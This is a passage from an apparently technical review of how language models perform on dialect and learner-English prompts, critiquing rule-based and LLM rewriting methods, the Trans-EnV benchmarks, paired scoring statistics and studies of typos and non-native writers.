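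The speakers corrected the faulty questions, which showed how much the faults had affected scores. BERT, the small language model described earlier, had an F1 score of 77.2 on the standard questions, 70.8 on the machine-made Indian English and 72.3 on the corrected version. F1 gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. The corrections removed about a quarter of the apparent loss, so Ziems and colleagues treat a score on machine-made dialect as a lower bound on performance with real dialect.

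That may not hold in general. De Timmerman and colleagues cite a study of reasoning problems in which rule-based African American English lowered scores considerably less than rewrites by people did. The two results are compatible because the Indian English speakers were editing the program's sentences, so their corrections mostly removed features. People who rewrite a problem freely can also change its vocabulary, which Multi-VALUE's rules mostly leave alone. A score on rule-based text can therefore be too high or too low.

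The missing vocabulary is a serious gap. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about tidying a linen closet, which an Irish person would call a hot press. A model could handle every Irish grammatical construction and still fail to recognize the term. The rules also leave out pragmatics, which is how people use language in a situation, including how directly they ask, how they soften a complaint, and whether they would use dialect with a shop's assistant at all. As Ziems and colleagues acknowledge, speakers use more or fewer dialect features to suit the occasion, and the atlas comes from linguists' work on speech, so its spellings may differ from what speakers type.

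The atlas may also be out of date. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists to rate its features again, and the new ratings agreed with the old ones only 34 percent of the time. That is low for a resource that so many tests depend on, though some disagreement is inevitable on a four-point scale with a handful of raters.

The atlas lists more features for some dialects than for others, so the size of the measured dialect effect depends partly on how many changes the program makes. Harvey and colleagues counted 76 features for Appalachian English, 19 of them pervasive, and 32 for Chicano English, only one of them pervasive. Many of their Chicano English prompts came out identical to the originals. Some Appalachian English prompts had so many changes that the researchers judged the meaning lost and generated replacements.

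Including unchanged prompts makes the average drop in score smaller. In CoQA, the program altered only 21.6 percent of the questions for Chicano English, and BERT's score fell by 0.6 points. If its score on the unaltered questions stayed the same, its score on the altered ones fell by nearly 3 points. Researchers should report scores on altered prompts separately.

Despite these faults, rules allow experiments that natural text does not. A researcher can add one feature at a time, or vary the number of features while keeping the content fixed. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compares sentences containing one inserted feature of African American English with sentences containing at least three. Models' stereotyped associations were more than twice as strong for the sentences with at least three.

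### Rewriting by a language model

Asking a language model to rewrite a prompt takes little effort and gives fluent text, and the model can change vocabulary too. Harvey and colleagues advise against it because models tend to caricature. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) describes 15,000 texts that a model rewrote into five dialects for a test of hate-speech detection. The model added stock phrases such as "Blimey mate" for British English and "Wah gwaan" for Jamaican. The researchers, who speak the dialects, found most of the samples they checked reasonable. But 372 of the outputs were refusals to write offensive content, which would have become test items if nobody had looked.

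*Generative AI and linguistic diversity in academic writing and publishing* (2026) describes asking ChatGPT for a Nigerian English version of an academic text. ChatGPT exaggerated the features that people associate with Nigerian English online so much that the text no longer read as academic. Another writing assistant produced Nigerian Pidgin, which eWAVE lists as a separate variety. Each was a single attempt, so they don't show how often these problems occur.

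*Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) compares tweets that three models from 2024 wrote in the dialect with about 110,000 real tweets. Llama-3-8B used "ain't" in 881 of every 10,000 sentences, 3.6 times the human rate of 242. Gemma-2-27B (202) and GPT-4o-mini (116) used it less often than people. In a second experiment, the models played an African American person from a particular city telling their life story, with no mention of dialect in the prompt. Gemma used "ain't" three times as often as real interviewees, and GPT-4o-mini almost never used it. The stories also relied on stereotypes such as absent fathers, gangs, and basketball as an escape.

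So a model can exaggerate a dialect by overusing one familiar marker while neglecting the rest of the grammar. Dunlap and McCoy conclude that models underuse most of the seven features they examined, but their evidence is weaker for features other than "ain't". For example, their program for finding habitual "be" classified 99 percent of sentences correctly in a small check, but habitual "be" occurs in fewer than 1 percent of sentences, so the program's errors could easily outnumber the real cases.

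Without an instruction to imitate, models tend toward standard English. De Timmerman and colleagues asked two models, one of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, to continue their interview excerpts. Between 5.0 and 7.5 percent of the generated turns contained at least one of the five dialect features, compared with 14 percent of the turns that people actually spoke. (The human figure comes from only 100 turns, so it is imprecise.)

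Imitations of learner English also vary in quality. In *Can LLMs Simulate L2-English Dialogue?* (2025), GPT-4o's dialogues generally resembled real ones for speakers of Cantonese, Japanese and Malay, and differed more for first languages whose grammar is less like English. Japanese doesn't fit this pattern, since its grammar is also very unlike English.

Some systems try to combine the two approaches by giving a language model one grammatical rule at a time, as Lee and colleagues do. The instructions can introduce errors of their own. Oh and colleagues found a guideline on verb tense that changed "She visited the museum yesterday" to "She has visited the museum." A model following that example learned to delete time expressions, so it changed "It rained on Monday" to "It has rained", which omits the day.

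Whichever method produced the variants, speakers should judge whether the text sounds like a person or an imitation. They can use the test from the annotation guide in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, which is whether the writer piles up features as no real speaker would, misuses them, or seems to be mocking. Speakers who have not seen the original should also try to answer the rewritten question. If they can't, or if their answer differs from the key, the item is flawed and a model's failure on it means little.

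### Scores

Suppose a test has n pairs. Let b be the number that the model gets right in standard English and wrong in the variant, and c the number that go the other way. Two scores describe the effect of the change in phrasing:

accuracy drop = (standard accuracy) − (variant accuracy) = (b − c) / n

flip rate = (b + c) / n

The accuracy drop is the net loss. The flip rate counts every pair in which the model answered only one phrasing correctly, including pairs where that phrasing was the variant.

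Two more scores describe a whole population of users. If group g sends a share w_g of all requests and gets right answers with accuracy A_g, then

deployed accuracy = Σ w_g · A_g

worst-group accuracy = the smallest A_g

In a hypothetical product, three groups of users send 60, 30 and 10 percent of the requests and get right answers 90, 86 and 82 percent of the time. Deployed accuracy is 0.6 × 90 + 0.3 × 86 + 0.1 × 82 = 88.0 percent, close to the largest group's 90 percent. But the third group gets wrong answers 18 percent of the time, 1.8 times the first group's rate of 10 percent.

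Worst-group accuracy reveals this, but it is noisy. With 100 test prompts for the third group, a measured accuracy of 82 percent has a margin of error of about 7.5 points. When a test covers many small groups, one of them will probably look bad by chance.

Predicting how a product will perform requires each group's real requests, because group accuracies from matched prompts leave out differences in what the groups ask for.

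Score differences are clearest in percentage points. Ziems and colleagues report that BERT scored 25.4 percent lower on Singapore English than on standard English. The scores were 61.5 and 77.2, a drop of 15.7 points, or about 20 percent of the standard English score. The 25.4 percent figure seems to come from dividing the drop by the lower score.

Researchers also have to decide which replies count as correct. Harvey and colleagues read Rufus's replies themselves and recorded wrong answers separately from requests for clarification and claims not to know. If a language model scores the replies instead (an LLM judge), it should be given the standard version of the request, whichever version produced the reply. Otherwise the judge's own sensitivity to dialect could affect the score.

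### Separating phrasing from chance

Here is a second invented example, with 1,000 pairs:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard right** | 740 | 60 |
| **Standard wrong** | 35 | 165 |

Accuracy is 80.0 percent on the standard prompts and 77.5 percent on the variants, a drop of 2.5 points. The flip rate is (60 + 35) / 1,000 = 9.5 percent, nearly four times the drop in accuracy. Comparing only the two accuracies would miss most of the inconsistency.

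McNemar's test estimates whether a net drop like this could be luck. It ignores the 905 pairs where both answers were right or both were wrong, because they don't favor either phrasing. If phrasing made no difference to accuracy overall, each of the 95 flips would be equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 35)² / 95 ≈ 6.6.

This statistic exceeds 3.84 by chance 5 percent of the time and exceeds 6.6 about 1 percent of the time, so the drop is probably real. If the two accuracies came from separate sets of 1,000 questions instead of matched pairs, the standard error of the drop would be about 1.8 points rather than about 1.0, and a 2.5-point drop would not be significant at the 5 percent level.

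McNemar's test only detects whether pairs flip more often in one direction than the other. If 48 pairs had flipped one way and 47 the other, the flip rate would still be 9.5 percent, but the test statistic would be almost zero.

Testing many dialects also increases the chance of a false alarm. A common correction, which De Timmerman and colleagues use, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. With five dialects the threshold is 1 percent, so the example above, at 1.03 percent, would narrowly fail to reach significance.

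For scores that are not simply right or wrong, Ziems et al. and De Timmerman et al. use a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test items thousands of times, keeping each item's versions together, and measures how much the score difference varies. Items that depend on one another should also stay together. For instance, CoQA's questions form conversations, and Ziems et al. found that a mistake on one question could cause mistakes on later ones.

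These calculations don't show how many of the 95 flips were due to phrasing. A chatbot usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. If a model has a 90 percent chance of answering a question correctly, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18 percent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). A study that runs each version once would count those disagreements as sensitivity to phrasing.

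The remedy is to run each prompt again and measure how often the model disagrees with itself. It's best to do this for both versions. Let p be the chance of a right answer to the standard prompt and q the chance for the variant. For a single pair, the expected flip rates are:

- between the two phrasings: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- between two runs of the standard prompt: 2p(1 − p)
- between two runs of the variant: 2q(1 − q)

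Subtracting the average of the two rerun flip rates from the flip rate between phrasings leaves (p − q)², which is zero when phrasing makes no difference. In the invented example, suppose that rerunning the standard prompts produces 60 flips and rerunning the variants produces 70. The average is 65, so only 30 of the 95 flips between phrasings, or 3.0 percent of the pairs, exceed what random sampling would produce.

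This excess can look deceptively small because it is the square of the change in accuracy. If a change in phrasing lowers the chance of a right answer to a question from 90 to 70 percent, the excess flip rate is only 4 percent, even though accuracy on that question drops by 20 points. A study should therefore report both.

The number of reruns a test needs depends on how much the answers vary. Rufus gave the same response when a question was repeated, so Harvey and colleagues asked each question once. De Timmerman and colleagues asked their models to identify each dialect feature five times and took the majority answer. Majority voting is sensible for labeling text, but it would overstate a chatbot's accuracy, since most users ask only once. A model that is right 70 percent of the time would score 84 percent by majority vote over five runs.

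The flips that remain after this correction may have nothing to do with dialect, because some models change their answers after any rewording. To check for this, each prompt needs a third version that is reworded but still in standard English. If this version causes as many flips as the dialect version, the model is sensitive to wording in general. Rule-based variants also need to be generated more than once, because Multi-VALUE makes random choices and can turn the same question into different prompts.

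## Benchmarks rewritten by machine into dialect and learner English

One of the largest tests of phrasing uses Trans-EnV, the system that rewrites benchmarks by having a language model make one grammatical change at a time. Lee and colleagues, who presented it at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, produced about 952,000 rewritten items in 38 varieties of English and tested seven models on them. On five of the six benchmarks, accuracy fell by only a point or two in dialect. In beginners' English it fell by 8 to 39 points. The scores suggest that for many of the rewritten questions, the answer key is no longer correct or there is no clear answer, so the larger losses may overstate how poorly the models serve people who write basic English.

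### How Trans-EnV rewrites a question

Each variety has a list of features. For the 18 dialects, Lee and colleagues took only the features that eWAVE's experts rated pervasive or obligatory, which avoids Multi-VALUE's problem of making rare features too common. The other 20 varieties are learner English, covering ten first languages at CEFR levels A and B. Each of their lists combines errors typical of speakers of that first language with constructions that writers at that level have not yet mastered.

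To find the typical errors, Lee's team ran an automatic grammar checker over three collections of learners' writing and grouped what it flagged into 42 types. They then used t-tests to find the types associated with a particular first language among writers at the same level. This gave about ten types for each language and level.

The resulting lists are a rough guide to how learners write. Testing 42 types in 20 groups means 840 tests, and at a 5 percent threshold about 40 of those would come out significant by chance. Some entries seem to reflect what the grammar checker can detect more than how learners write. "Couple times" for "a couple of times" is on the lists for Arabic, French, German and Italian, while confusing "effects" with "affects" is on the Turkish list. Leaving out articles is on neither the Chinese nor the Russian list, although Derkach and Alexopoulou found that speakers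 of both languages have trouble with articles. However, a specialist in second language acquisition and native speakers of Spanish and French checked the lists.

GPT-4 then turned each feature into a guideline with two parts. The qualification part has yes-or-no questions about whether the feature can apply, and the application part gives the change to make. For the dialect feature "myself" in place of "I", the questions are whether the sentence has a subject with parts joined by "and" or "or", and whether one of those parts is "I". If both answers are yes, the model replaces "I" with "myself", and "my brother and I" becomes "my brother and myself".

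The program rewrites a benchmark question as follows:

1. For learner English only, a model replaces words above the target level with simpler synonyms. Up to 15 percent of the words may stay above the level, because real texts at levels A and B contain some harder words. If the model can't simplify a question enough, the program drops it.
2. The program puts the variety's features in random order.
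3. For each feature, Google's Gemma-2-27B answers the qualification questions and makes the change if every answer is yes.
4. After each change, Llama-3.3-70B acts as a semantic checker, comparing the new version with the standard one. If it judges that the meaning has changed, the program discards that change and moves on to the next feature.

In one example, "There are 66 fish in the fish tank" first becomes "There are 66 fishs in the fish tank" and then "There's 66 fishs in the fish tank." An item receives about two changes on average.

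Dropping the difficult questions affects some of the comparisons. At level A, the program kept only 7,246 of the 14,042 questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. The learner and dialect scores are listed beside the same standard English scores, which therefore seem to cover the whole benchmark. If so, part of the measured change on MMLU comes from comparing different sets of questions. The problem is small for the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, where the program kept 92 percent of the questions.

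### Losses by benchmark

The table shows the average loss across models in percentage points, calculated from the results of Lee and colleagues and rounded.

| Benchmark | Task | Dialects | Learner English, level A |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 1 | 8 |
| ARC | School science questions | 1 | 11 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 2 | 16 |
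| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 1 | 9 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic word problems | 2 | 19 |
| WinoGrande | Filling a blank with one of two options | 11 | 39 |

Lee's team classifies the first three as knowledge tasks and the last three as reasoning tasks. For dialects, they report average losses of 1.3 points on knowledge tasks and 4.7 on reasoning tasks. For learner English, the losses are 10.9 and 22.6 points, respectively. They conclude that reasoning tasks are more sensitive to phrasing.

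That conclusion depends heavily on WinoGrande. Without it, the average dialect loss on reasoning tasks is 1.3 points, the same as on knowledge tasks. The average loss for learner English is about 13 points, slightly more than on knowledge tasks. The paper's largest reported losses, 12.5 points for dialects and 46.3 for learner English, also come from WinoGrande.

The paper also suggests that models trained to reason step by step are more robust, and names o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B (a version of Llama trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model). The evidence for this is weak. On GSM8K at level A, DeepSeek-R1-70B lost 15.6 points, while the other models lost between 19 and 21. But it had the lowest standard score, 91.1 percent, and its score after the loss was about the same as most of the others. On HellaSwag, o4-mini scored 79.4 percent on the standard questions and at least 84.3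 percent on every dialect. It's unlikely that every dialect made the questions easier, so something probably went wrong when it answered the standard ones. The low standard score makes any loss from dialect look smaller than it is.

Level A was harder than level B on four of the six benchmarks, but usually not by much. On GSM8K the difference was about three points. The writer's first language mattered far more. At level A, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.6 percent on the Italian version and 70.2 percent on the Arabic version.

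### Linguistic distance and accuracy loss

Lee and colleagues propose that models do worse on a variety the further it is from standard English. They scored each dialect on 235 eWAVE features, giving 1 to a pervasive feature, 0.5 or 0.25 to rarer ones and 0 to an absent one. They then compressed these scores mathematically and measured the straight-line distance between each dialect and Colloquial American English, which stood in for the standard. On ARC and WinoGrande, performance tended to drop more for more distant dialects.

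But as with Multi-VALUE, the more distant dialects also receive more changes. In WinoGrande, the program made an average of 0.3 changes per item for the dialects of southeast England, leaving three quarters of the items unchanged, and 7.6 per item for Newfoundland English. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1 percent on the original questions, 90.0 percent on the southeast England version and 68.3 percent on the Newfoundland version. Across all 18 dialects, the correlation between the number of changes and Gemini's score is −0.75 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

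This is partly realistic, because speakers of distant dialects do use more non-standard features. But it makes the good score for southeast England weak evidence of how well models understand people there. To find out whether distance itself matters, a researcher would need to compare dialects with the same number of changes per item.

For learner English, the researchers used the US Defense Language Institute's ranking of how hard each language is for English speakers to learn. French, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish are in the easiest of its four categories, and Arabic, Chinese and Japanese in the hardest. They reported smaller losses for the two easier categories than for the two harder.

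The number of changes predicts the scores much better than the difficulty category does. On GSM8K at level A, across the ten first languages, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score has a correlation of −0.84 with the number of changes and −0.30 with the difficulty category. Italian and Spanish, for example, are closely related, are both in the easiest category, and both let speakers leave out a subject pronoun. But the program made 1.2 changes per item for Italian, where Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 86.6 percent, and 3.5 for Spanish, where it scored 70.8 percent. It scored 80.0 percent for Japanese, which is in the hardest category.

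Lee's team also suggest that models do better on varieties with more training data, noting that two large web collections contain more French and Italian text than Arabic and Turkish text. But a model would need training on English written by Arabic speakers, and the amount of Arabic text on the web is a poor guide to how much of that English exists.

### Signs of damaged questions

Lee and colleagues' results suggest that scores fell on at least GSM8K and WinoGrande because rewriting damaged the questions, although the researchers treat the losses as weaknesses in the models. The damage is inferred from the scores, because the researchers did not ask people to answer the rewritten questions.

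Here are all seven models on GSM8K at level A. The third column is the average over the ten first languages.

| Model | Standard | Level A average | Italian | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.0 | 71.9 | 82.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1 | 74.9 | 85.8 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 91.1 | 75.5 | 85.3 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.9 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 69.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.4 | 76.5 | 87.7 | 71.0 |
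| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.1 | 76.7 | 86.6 | 70.8 |

These models come from different companies and vary a lot in ability, yet six of them score within two points of one another. If the rewritten text were only harder to read, the strongest models would probably outscore the weakest by much more. If the rewriting had instead made about a fifth of the questions unanswerable, every model would fail those and answer the rest at its usual rate. A model that normally scores 96 percent would then score about 77 percent (0.96 × 0.8).

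Some feature of the Spanish version must lower scores more than any feature of the Italian one. A likely candidate is "omission of subject", which is on the lists for Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Turkish. In all seven models, and at both levels, each of these six languages scores lower on GSM8K than any of the four languages without that feature. With only ten languages and dozens of features, this pattern could be a coincidence, but it might not be, because leaving out a subject can make a problem ambiguous. The answer to this invented problem is 4: "Mia has 6 pens and Leo has 4. He loses 2. How many more pens does Mia have than Leo?" Without "he", the reader can't tell who lost the pens, and if it was Mia, the answer is 0.

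Spanish speakers leave out subjects when they write English. But in Spanish, people usually drop a subject when the listener can work out who is meant. A program that drops subjects wherever the grammar allows will also drop those that carry information. Real learners' questions may therefore lose information less often than the rewritten ones.

Prepositions have a similar problem. The car problem quoted earlier became "Joe has twice many car Robert" partly because the program applied "omission of a preposition", a feature on eight of the ten lists. The semantic checker should have rejected the result, but its instructions were to ignore grammar, including missing or incorrect prepositions. That is a bad rule for arithmetic, where a price that falls by 5 dollars is different from one that falls to 5 dollars.

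WinoGrande shows the clearest signs of damage. The *WINOGRANDE* documentation page in Inspect Evals, a public collection of model tests, describes it as a fill-in-the-blank task with two options, so guessing should give 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 91.1 percent on the standard questions and 44.6 percent at level A. All seven models averaged between 38 and 48 percent.

Models can do worse than guessing, probably partly because the instructions said they could either guess or reply "none of the above" if no option matched. Since "none of the above" counts as wrong, a model that gives this reply to a broken question scores lower than one that guesses. Lee and colleagues do not report how often models gave this reply.

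The grammatical changes can't explain much of the fall. French learner English at level A had 1.1 changes per WinoGrande item and Spanish had 3.6, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.9 percent on one and 45.0 on the other. It scored 79.4 percent on the dialect versions, which averaged 3.2 changes. Only the learner versions go through the vocabulary step, so that step is the most likely cause. In it, a model is told to replace words with simpler synonyms, but not to keep the blank or the words that match the two options. If the model fills in the blank, the item no longer contains a question. The rewritten items are public, so this would be easy to check.

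In the paper's first quality check, three annotators with academic-level English judged 25 outputs from each of six candidate rewriting models. An output passed if a majority agreed that the model had followed the guideline and kept the meaning. Five of the six models scored at least 92 percent. One of them was Gemma-2-27B, which scored 23 out of 25 and which the researchers then used for the benchmarks.

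Twenty-five outputs are too few to be conclusive, since 23 approvals are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74 to 99 percent. The annotators also judged whether each output had followed a feature's guideline, so they probably did not see errors from the vocabulary step. Someone who has just read the standard version can easily tell what "twice many car Robert" means, but a model taking the test is given only the rewritten question.

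The second check was larger. Annotators labeled 200 outputs that the semantic checker had accepted and 200 that it had rejected. The paper gives its precision as 83.6 percent, which most naturally means that 83.6 percent of the accepted outputs had kept their meaning, so about one in six had not. (The paper doesn't spell this out. If precision refers to the rejected outputs instead, only about 5 of the 200 accepted ones had changed meaning.)

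One in six is close to the one in five that would explain the GSM8K scores, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The annotators seem to have judged one change at a time, while a GSM8K question at level A received between one and four. If each change had an independent one-in-six chance of altering the meaning, three changes would alter it 42 percent of the time. But many questions whose meaning has changed still have the same answer. Either way, the figures are hard to reconcile with the dataset's documentation, in which the researchers state that they verified that it contains no errors.

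The other benchmarks look less damaged. On ARC at level A, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 9.7 points and GPT-4o-mini lost 13.9, so the size of the loss depends at least partly on the model. The shared ceiling on GSM8K could instead come from weaknesses that all seven models have in common, since they were trained on similar web text.

Fluent readers can help show whether errors come from the models or the rewriting by answering the rewritten questions without seeing the originals. If they usually give the answer in the key where models don't, the errors come from the models. If they agree on a different answer, the rewrite changed the question. If they say they can't tell, it removed something they needed. About 300 questions would be enough to estimate the share damaged by rewriting to within 5 percentage points. Readers who share the learner's first language should also take part, because they might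 recover a meaning that others miss.

Comparing the models' wrong answers would take even less work. On an arithmetic problem, models that misread the question in different ways should produce different numbers. If most of them give the same number and it differs from the answer key, the rewrite has probably changed the question.

### Learner English with typing errors

Learners also make typos, and in a Harvard study, *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learner English and typos make each other's effects worse. They used Trans-EnV to produce level A English for eight first languages, then added typos with MulTypo at error rates of 0.1, 0.4 or 0.7. MulTypo inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps letters, taking account of which keys are adjacent, and is more likely to alter longer words.

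The four models were GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. Each answered standard questions, questions with typing errors, questions in learner English and questions with both. Three of the six benchmarks were MMLU, GSM8K and HellaSwag. The other three require free-form replies: MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversation, IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and AlpacaFarm compares a model's reply with a reference answer.

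In almost every comparison, the combination was worse than either problem alone. To find out whether the two losses simply add up, Liu and colleagues calculated an interaction:

δ = (loss from learner English + loss from typing errors) − loss from both together

If δ is zero, the combined loss equals the sum of the separate losses. A positive δ means the combination does less harm than that sum, and a negative δ means it does more.

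On MMLU, they report an average δ of about 0.108, or 10.8 points, for GPT-5.2. Their own accuracy figures don't support this. Here are its scores with Arabic as the first language and the highest error rate:

| | No typing errors | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|
| **Standard English** | 85.7 | 80.8 |
| **Learner English** | 68.8 | 64.1 |

Learner English lowers the score by 16.9 points, typing errors by 4.9 and the two together by 21.6, so δ is 16.9 + 4.9 − 21.6 = 0.2 points. The average δ over all eight languages and all three error rates is almost exactly zero. The same calculation reproduces the paper's values for the other three models, so the GPT-5.2 value looks like a mistake.

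The paper's other large interaction on MMLU, 11.2 points for Llama, is also doubtful. Llama and Qwen have the same score on the clean standard questions, 69.2 percent, and the mildest typing errors lower Llama's score by 10.5 points in standard English but by about 1 point in learner English. A copying error in Llama's clean score would explain both oddities, though two models can score the same by chance. All 24 of Llama's interaction values depend on that score. If it were really 60 percent, for example, their average would fall from 11.2 points to 2.0. Qwen and DeepSeek have interactions of 0.4 and 1.3 points, so the reliable MMLU results are close to additive.

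If learner English and typing errors affect a model independently, the interaction δ should be slightly positive rather than zero, because a question already lost to learner English can't be lost again to a typing error. In the Arabic example, GPT-5.2 keeps 80 percent of its right answers with learner English and 94 percent with typing errors. Independent effects would give a combined score of 85.7 × 0.80 × 0.94, or about 65 percent, and a δ of about 1 point.

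On GSM8K the average interaction was 0.1 points. At the highest error rate, typing errors alone lowered the strongest models' scores by 5 to 7 points and the weakest models' by 18 to 19. Learner English alone lowered every model's score by 19 to 22 points. GPT-5.2 is far more capable than an 8-billion-parameter Llama and did much better on misspelled arithmetic problems, but it had no such advantage on the learner English from Trans-EnV. This pattern would be expected if typing errors made the questions harder to read while the rewriting made some of them impossible to answer. It also makes shared blind spots a less convincing explanation, though it doesn't rule them out.

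The results differ on the free-form tasks. On IFEval, typing errors at the highest rate lowered all four models' scores more than learner English did. DeepSeek lost 19.2 points to typing errors and only 0.6 to learner English, so it could evidently follow most of the instructions rewritten in learner English. GPT-5.2 lost 25.5 and 14.1 points respectively. Some of the loss from typing errors may again come from damage to the test. IFEval checks replies with fixed rules, so if an instruction asks for a particular word and a typing error changes that word, a reply that follows the instruction as written fails.

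On MT-Bench, the combination was worse than the sum for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek, better than the sum for Qwen, and close to it for Llama. On AlpacaFarm, it was slightly worse than the sum for all four. These interactions are uncertain too. For each of the three free-form benchmarks, the overall average Liu and colleagues report differs from the average of their four models. On MT-Bench, for instance, they report −0.028, but the models' values average −0.066. Weighting the models unequally could explain the difference, but Liu and colleagues don't mention doing so.

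## Which features of non-native prompts lower answer quality

A model may fail a machine-rewritten question because the rewriting was faulty, a problem that prompts written by people avoid. For *Native Design Bias*, Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2025) collected prompts from 124 writers. On tasks with a right answer, they found gaps of one or two percentage points between native and non-native writers, much smaller than the rewritten benchmarks suggest, though most of the non-native writers were very proficient. The study doesn't isolate which features of the writing caused the gaps. Experiments that vary spelling, grammar, vocabulary and detail suggest that non-native phrasing lowers answer quality most when it obscures or leaves out information the answer depends on.

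### Prompts by native and non-native writers

Reusens and her co-authors took 100 examples from each of ten existing datasets and removed part of each one. A writer saw the task, the remaining text and the intended output, and filled the gap to get the model to produce that output. Discarding invalid entries left 12,519 prompts.

The writers fell into three groups. The Western native group had learned English from native speakers of countries such as Britain, the United States, Canada or Australia. The other native speakers formed the non-Western native group. The remaining 86 writers were non-native, and 72 of them rated their English at C1 or C2, the two highest CEFR levels. Only one reported a level as low as B1.

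The researchers gave the prompts to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen1.5-7B. Six of the ten tasks were classification tasks, in which the model picks from a fixed set of answers. Five of these had an objectively right answer. In the sixth, the model had to guess how many stars a food reviewer meant to give. The table shows average accuracy in percent.

| Writers | Objective tasks | Star ratings |
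|---|---|---|
| Western native | 86.6 | 73.7 |
| Non-Western native | 84.9 | 79.9 |
| Non-native | 85.2 | 80.4 |

On the objective tasks, Western native speakers were 1.4 points ahead of non-native speakers and 1.7 ahead of non-Western native speakers. If learners' errors were the main cause, non-Western native speakers should have done better than non-native ones, but they did slightly worse. Dialect, culture or chance could explain this. Only two to five Western native speakers and at most three non-Western native speakers worked on each of the ten sets of examples, so one person with an unusual approach could noticeably change a group's score.

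The largest gap is in predicting star ratings, where models did worst with Western native speakers. When GPT-4o got one of their ratings wrong, it guessed too high about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for the other groups. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to cultural differences. They print two reviews, both meant to earn four stars. One complains about the price, while the other says the vegetables didn't disappoint and mentions no fault. GPT-4o rated one of them five stars. To get these ratings right, a model has to know how much praise a person puts in a four-star review, which has little to do with understanding their English.

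### A prompt pair

In one of the objective tasks, the model reads an absurd statement and chooses the best reason why it makes no sense. For "We eat many people", the writers had to supply three reasons, of which C was the best.

| Option | Native writer | Non-native writer |
|---|---|---|
| A | It is physically impossible to eat people. | We are not hungry. |
| B | We only eat one person, not many. | People can't be eaten. |
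| C | Humans do not eat other humans as that would be cannibalism. | Eating people is a crime. |

GPT-4o chose C for the native writer and B for the non-native writer. According to Reusens and colleagues, the non-native writer translated B directly from their first language and used it to mean what the native writer meant by A, so the two prompts have the same meaning.

That is hard to accept, because the non-native writer's English is correct (the only misspelling in the original pair, "phyiscally", is the native writer's). "People can't be eaten" is a good reason why the statement makes no sense, and arguably a better one than the law. Language may have played some part, because "can't" can mean "it's impossible" or "it isn't allowed", and B is plainly false only if "can't" means "it's impossible". But the main difference is that the two people wrote different multiple-choice questions.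 The non-native writer's question has two defensible answers, so GPT-4o may have understood it.

Other objective tasks have the same weakness. In one, the writer composes a question that a given sentence must either answer or fail to answer. Reusens and colleagues read through the errors and found that less fluent phrasing had made some wrong options look plausible and that models had misinterpreted some questions. These are real effects of ambiguous writing, but few chatbot users need to write a convincing wrong answer, so the 1.4-point gap combines the effects of language, content and skill at setting questions.

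Language probably accounts for some of the lower answer quality, since the non-native writers who rated their English higher got more correct answers from the models. But the study had only 14 writers at B1 or B2 and none at level A, so it provides little evidence about beginners, the group for which Trans-EnV's rewritten benchmarks showed the largest losses.

### Open-ended tasks and the earlier version

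In the four generation tasks, the model wrote a story ending, a news article, a paragraph of a medical paper or a paraphrase. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, rated the results for fluency, coherence and relevance. The three groups of writers received similar scores, but Western native speakers scored higher for coherence on story endings and paraphrases, the tasks with the shortest texts.

Reusens and colleagues suggest that longer prompts and answers give the model more context, and that developers optimize chat models for open-ended writing. The scoring of generation tasks may also have been less sensitive. A model that picks the wrong letter gets no credit, whereas a well-written article can earn full marks for fluency and coherence even if the user wanted something else. Unlike the classification score, the generation score is defined without an intended answer to compare with.

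The 2024 version of *Native Design Bias* reported that all five models did better on generation for non-native writers, but this was probably a product of the scoring. It compared each answer with the one the model gave to the original benchmark text, using measures such as BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. That favors writers who stay close to the original, as the non-native writers tended to do. In the paraphrasing task, one target sentence was "At this time of rapid change, those who lag behind fall into irrelevance." A non-native writer supplied "In this fast changing ages, whoever is lagging becomes irrelevant", while native speakers wrote freer versions about adapting and succeeding. The non-native advantage disappeared when the final version of the paper replaced word overlap with ratings.

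The classification findings changed less. The 2024 version compared all native speakers with all non-native speakers and found a significant native advantage for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Qwen, but not for GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o scored 94 percent for native speakers and 93 percent for non-native speakers. The final version separates the two native groups, reports averages without significance tests, and emphasizes Western speakers. Both versions also report that telling a model its user is a non-native speaker can lower accuracy, an effect separate from phrasing.

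### Translating real requests at controlled levels

A different approach starts from real requests and varies how well the English expresses them. Zhou and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, built a dataset of this kind, called FABLE, and used it as follows:

1. They took Chinese prompts from WildChat and ShareLM, two collections of real conversations with chatbots. They kept only the opening message of each conversation, and only writing tasks: summaries and arguments, editing, personal writing, translation and fiction.
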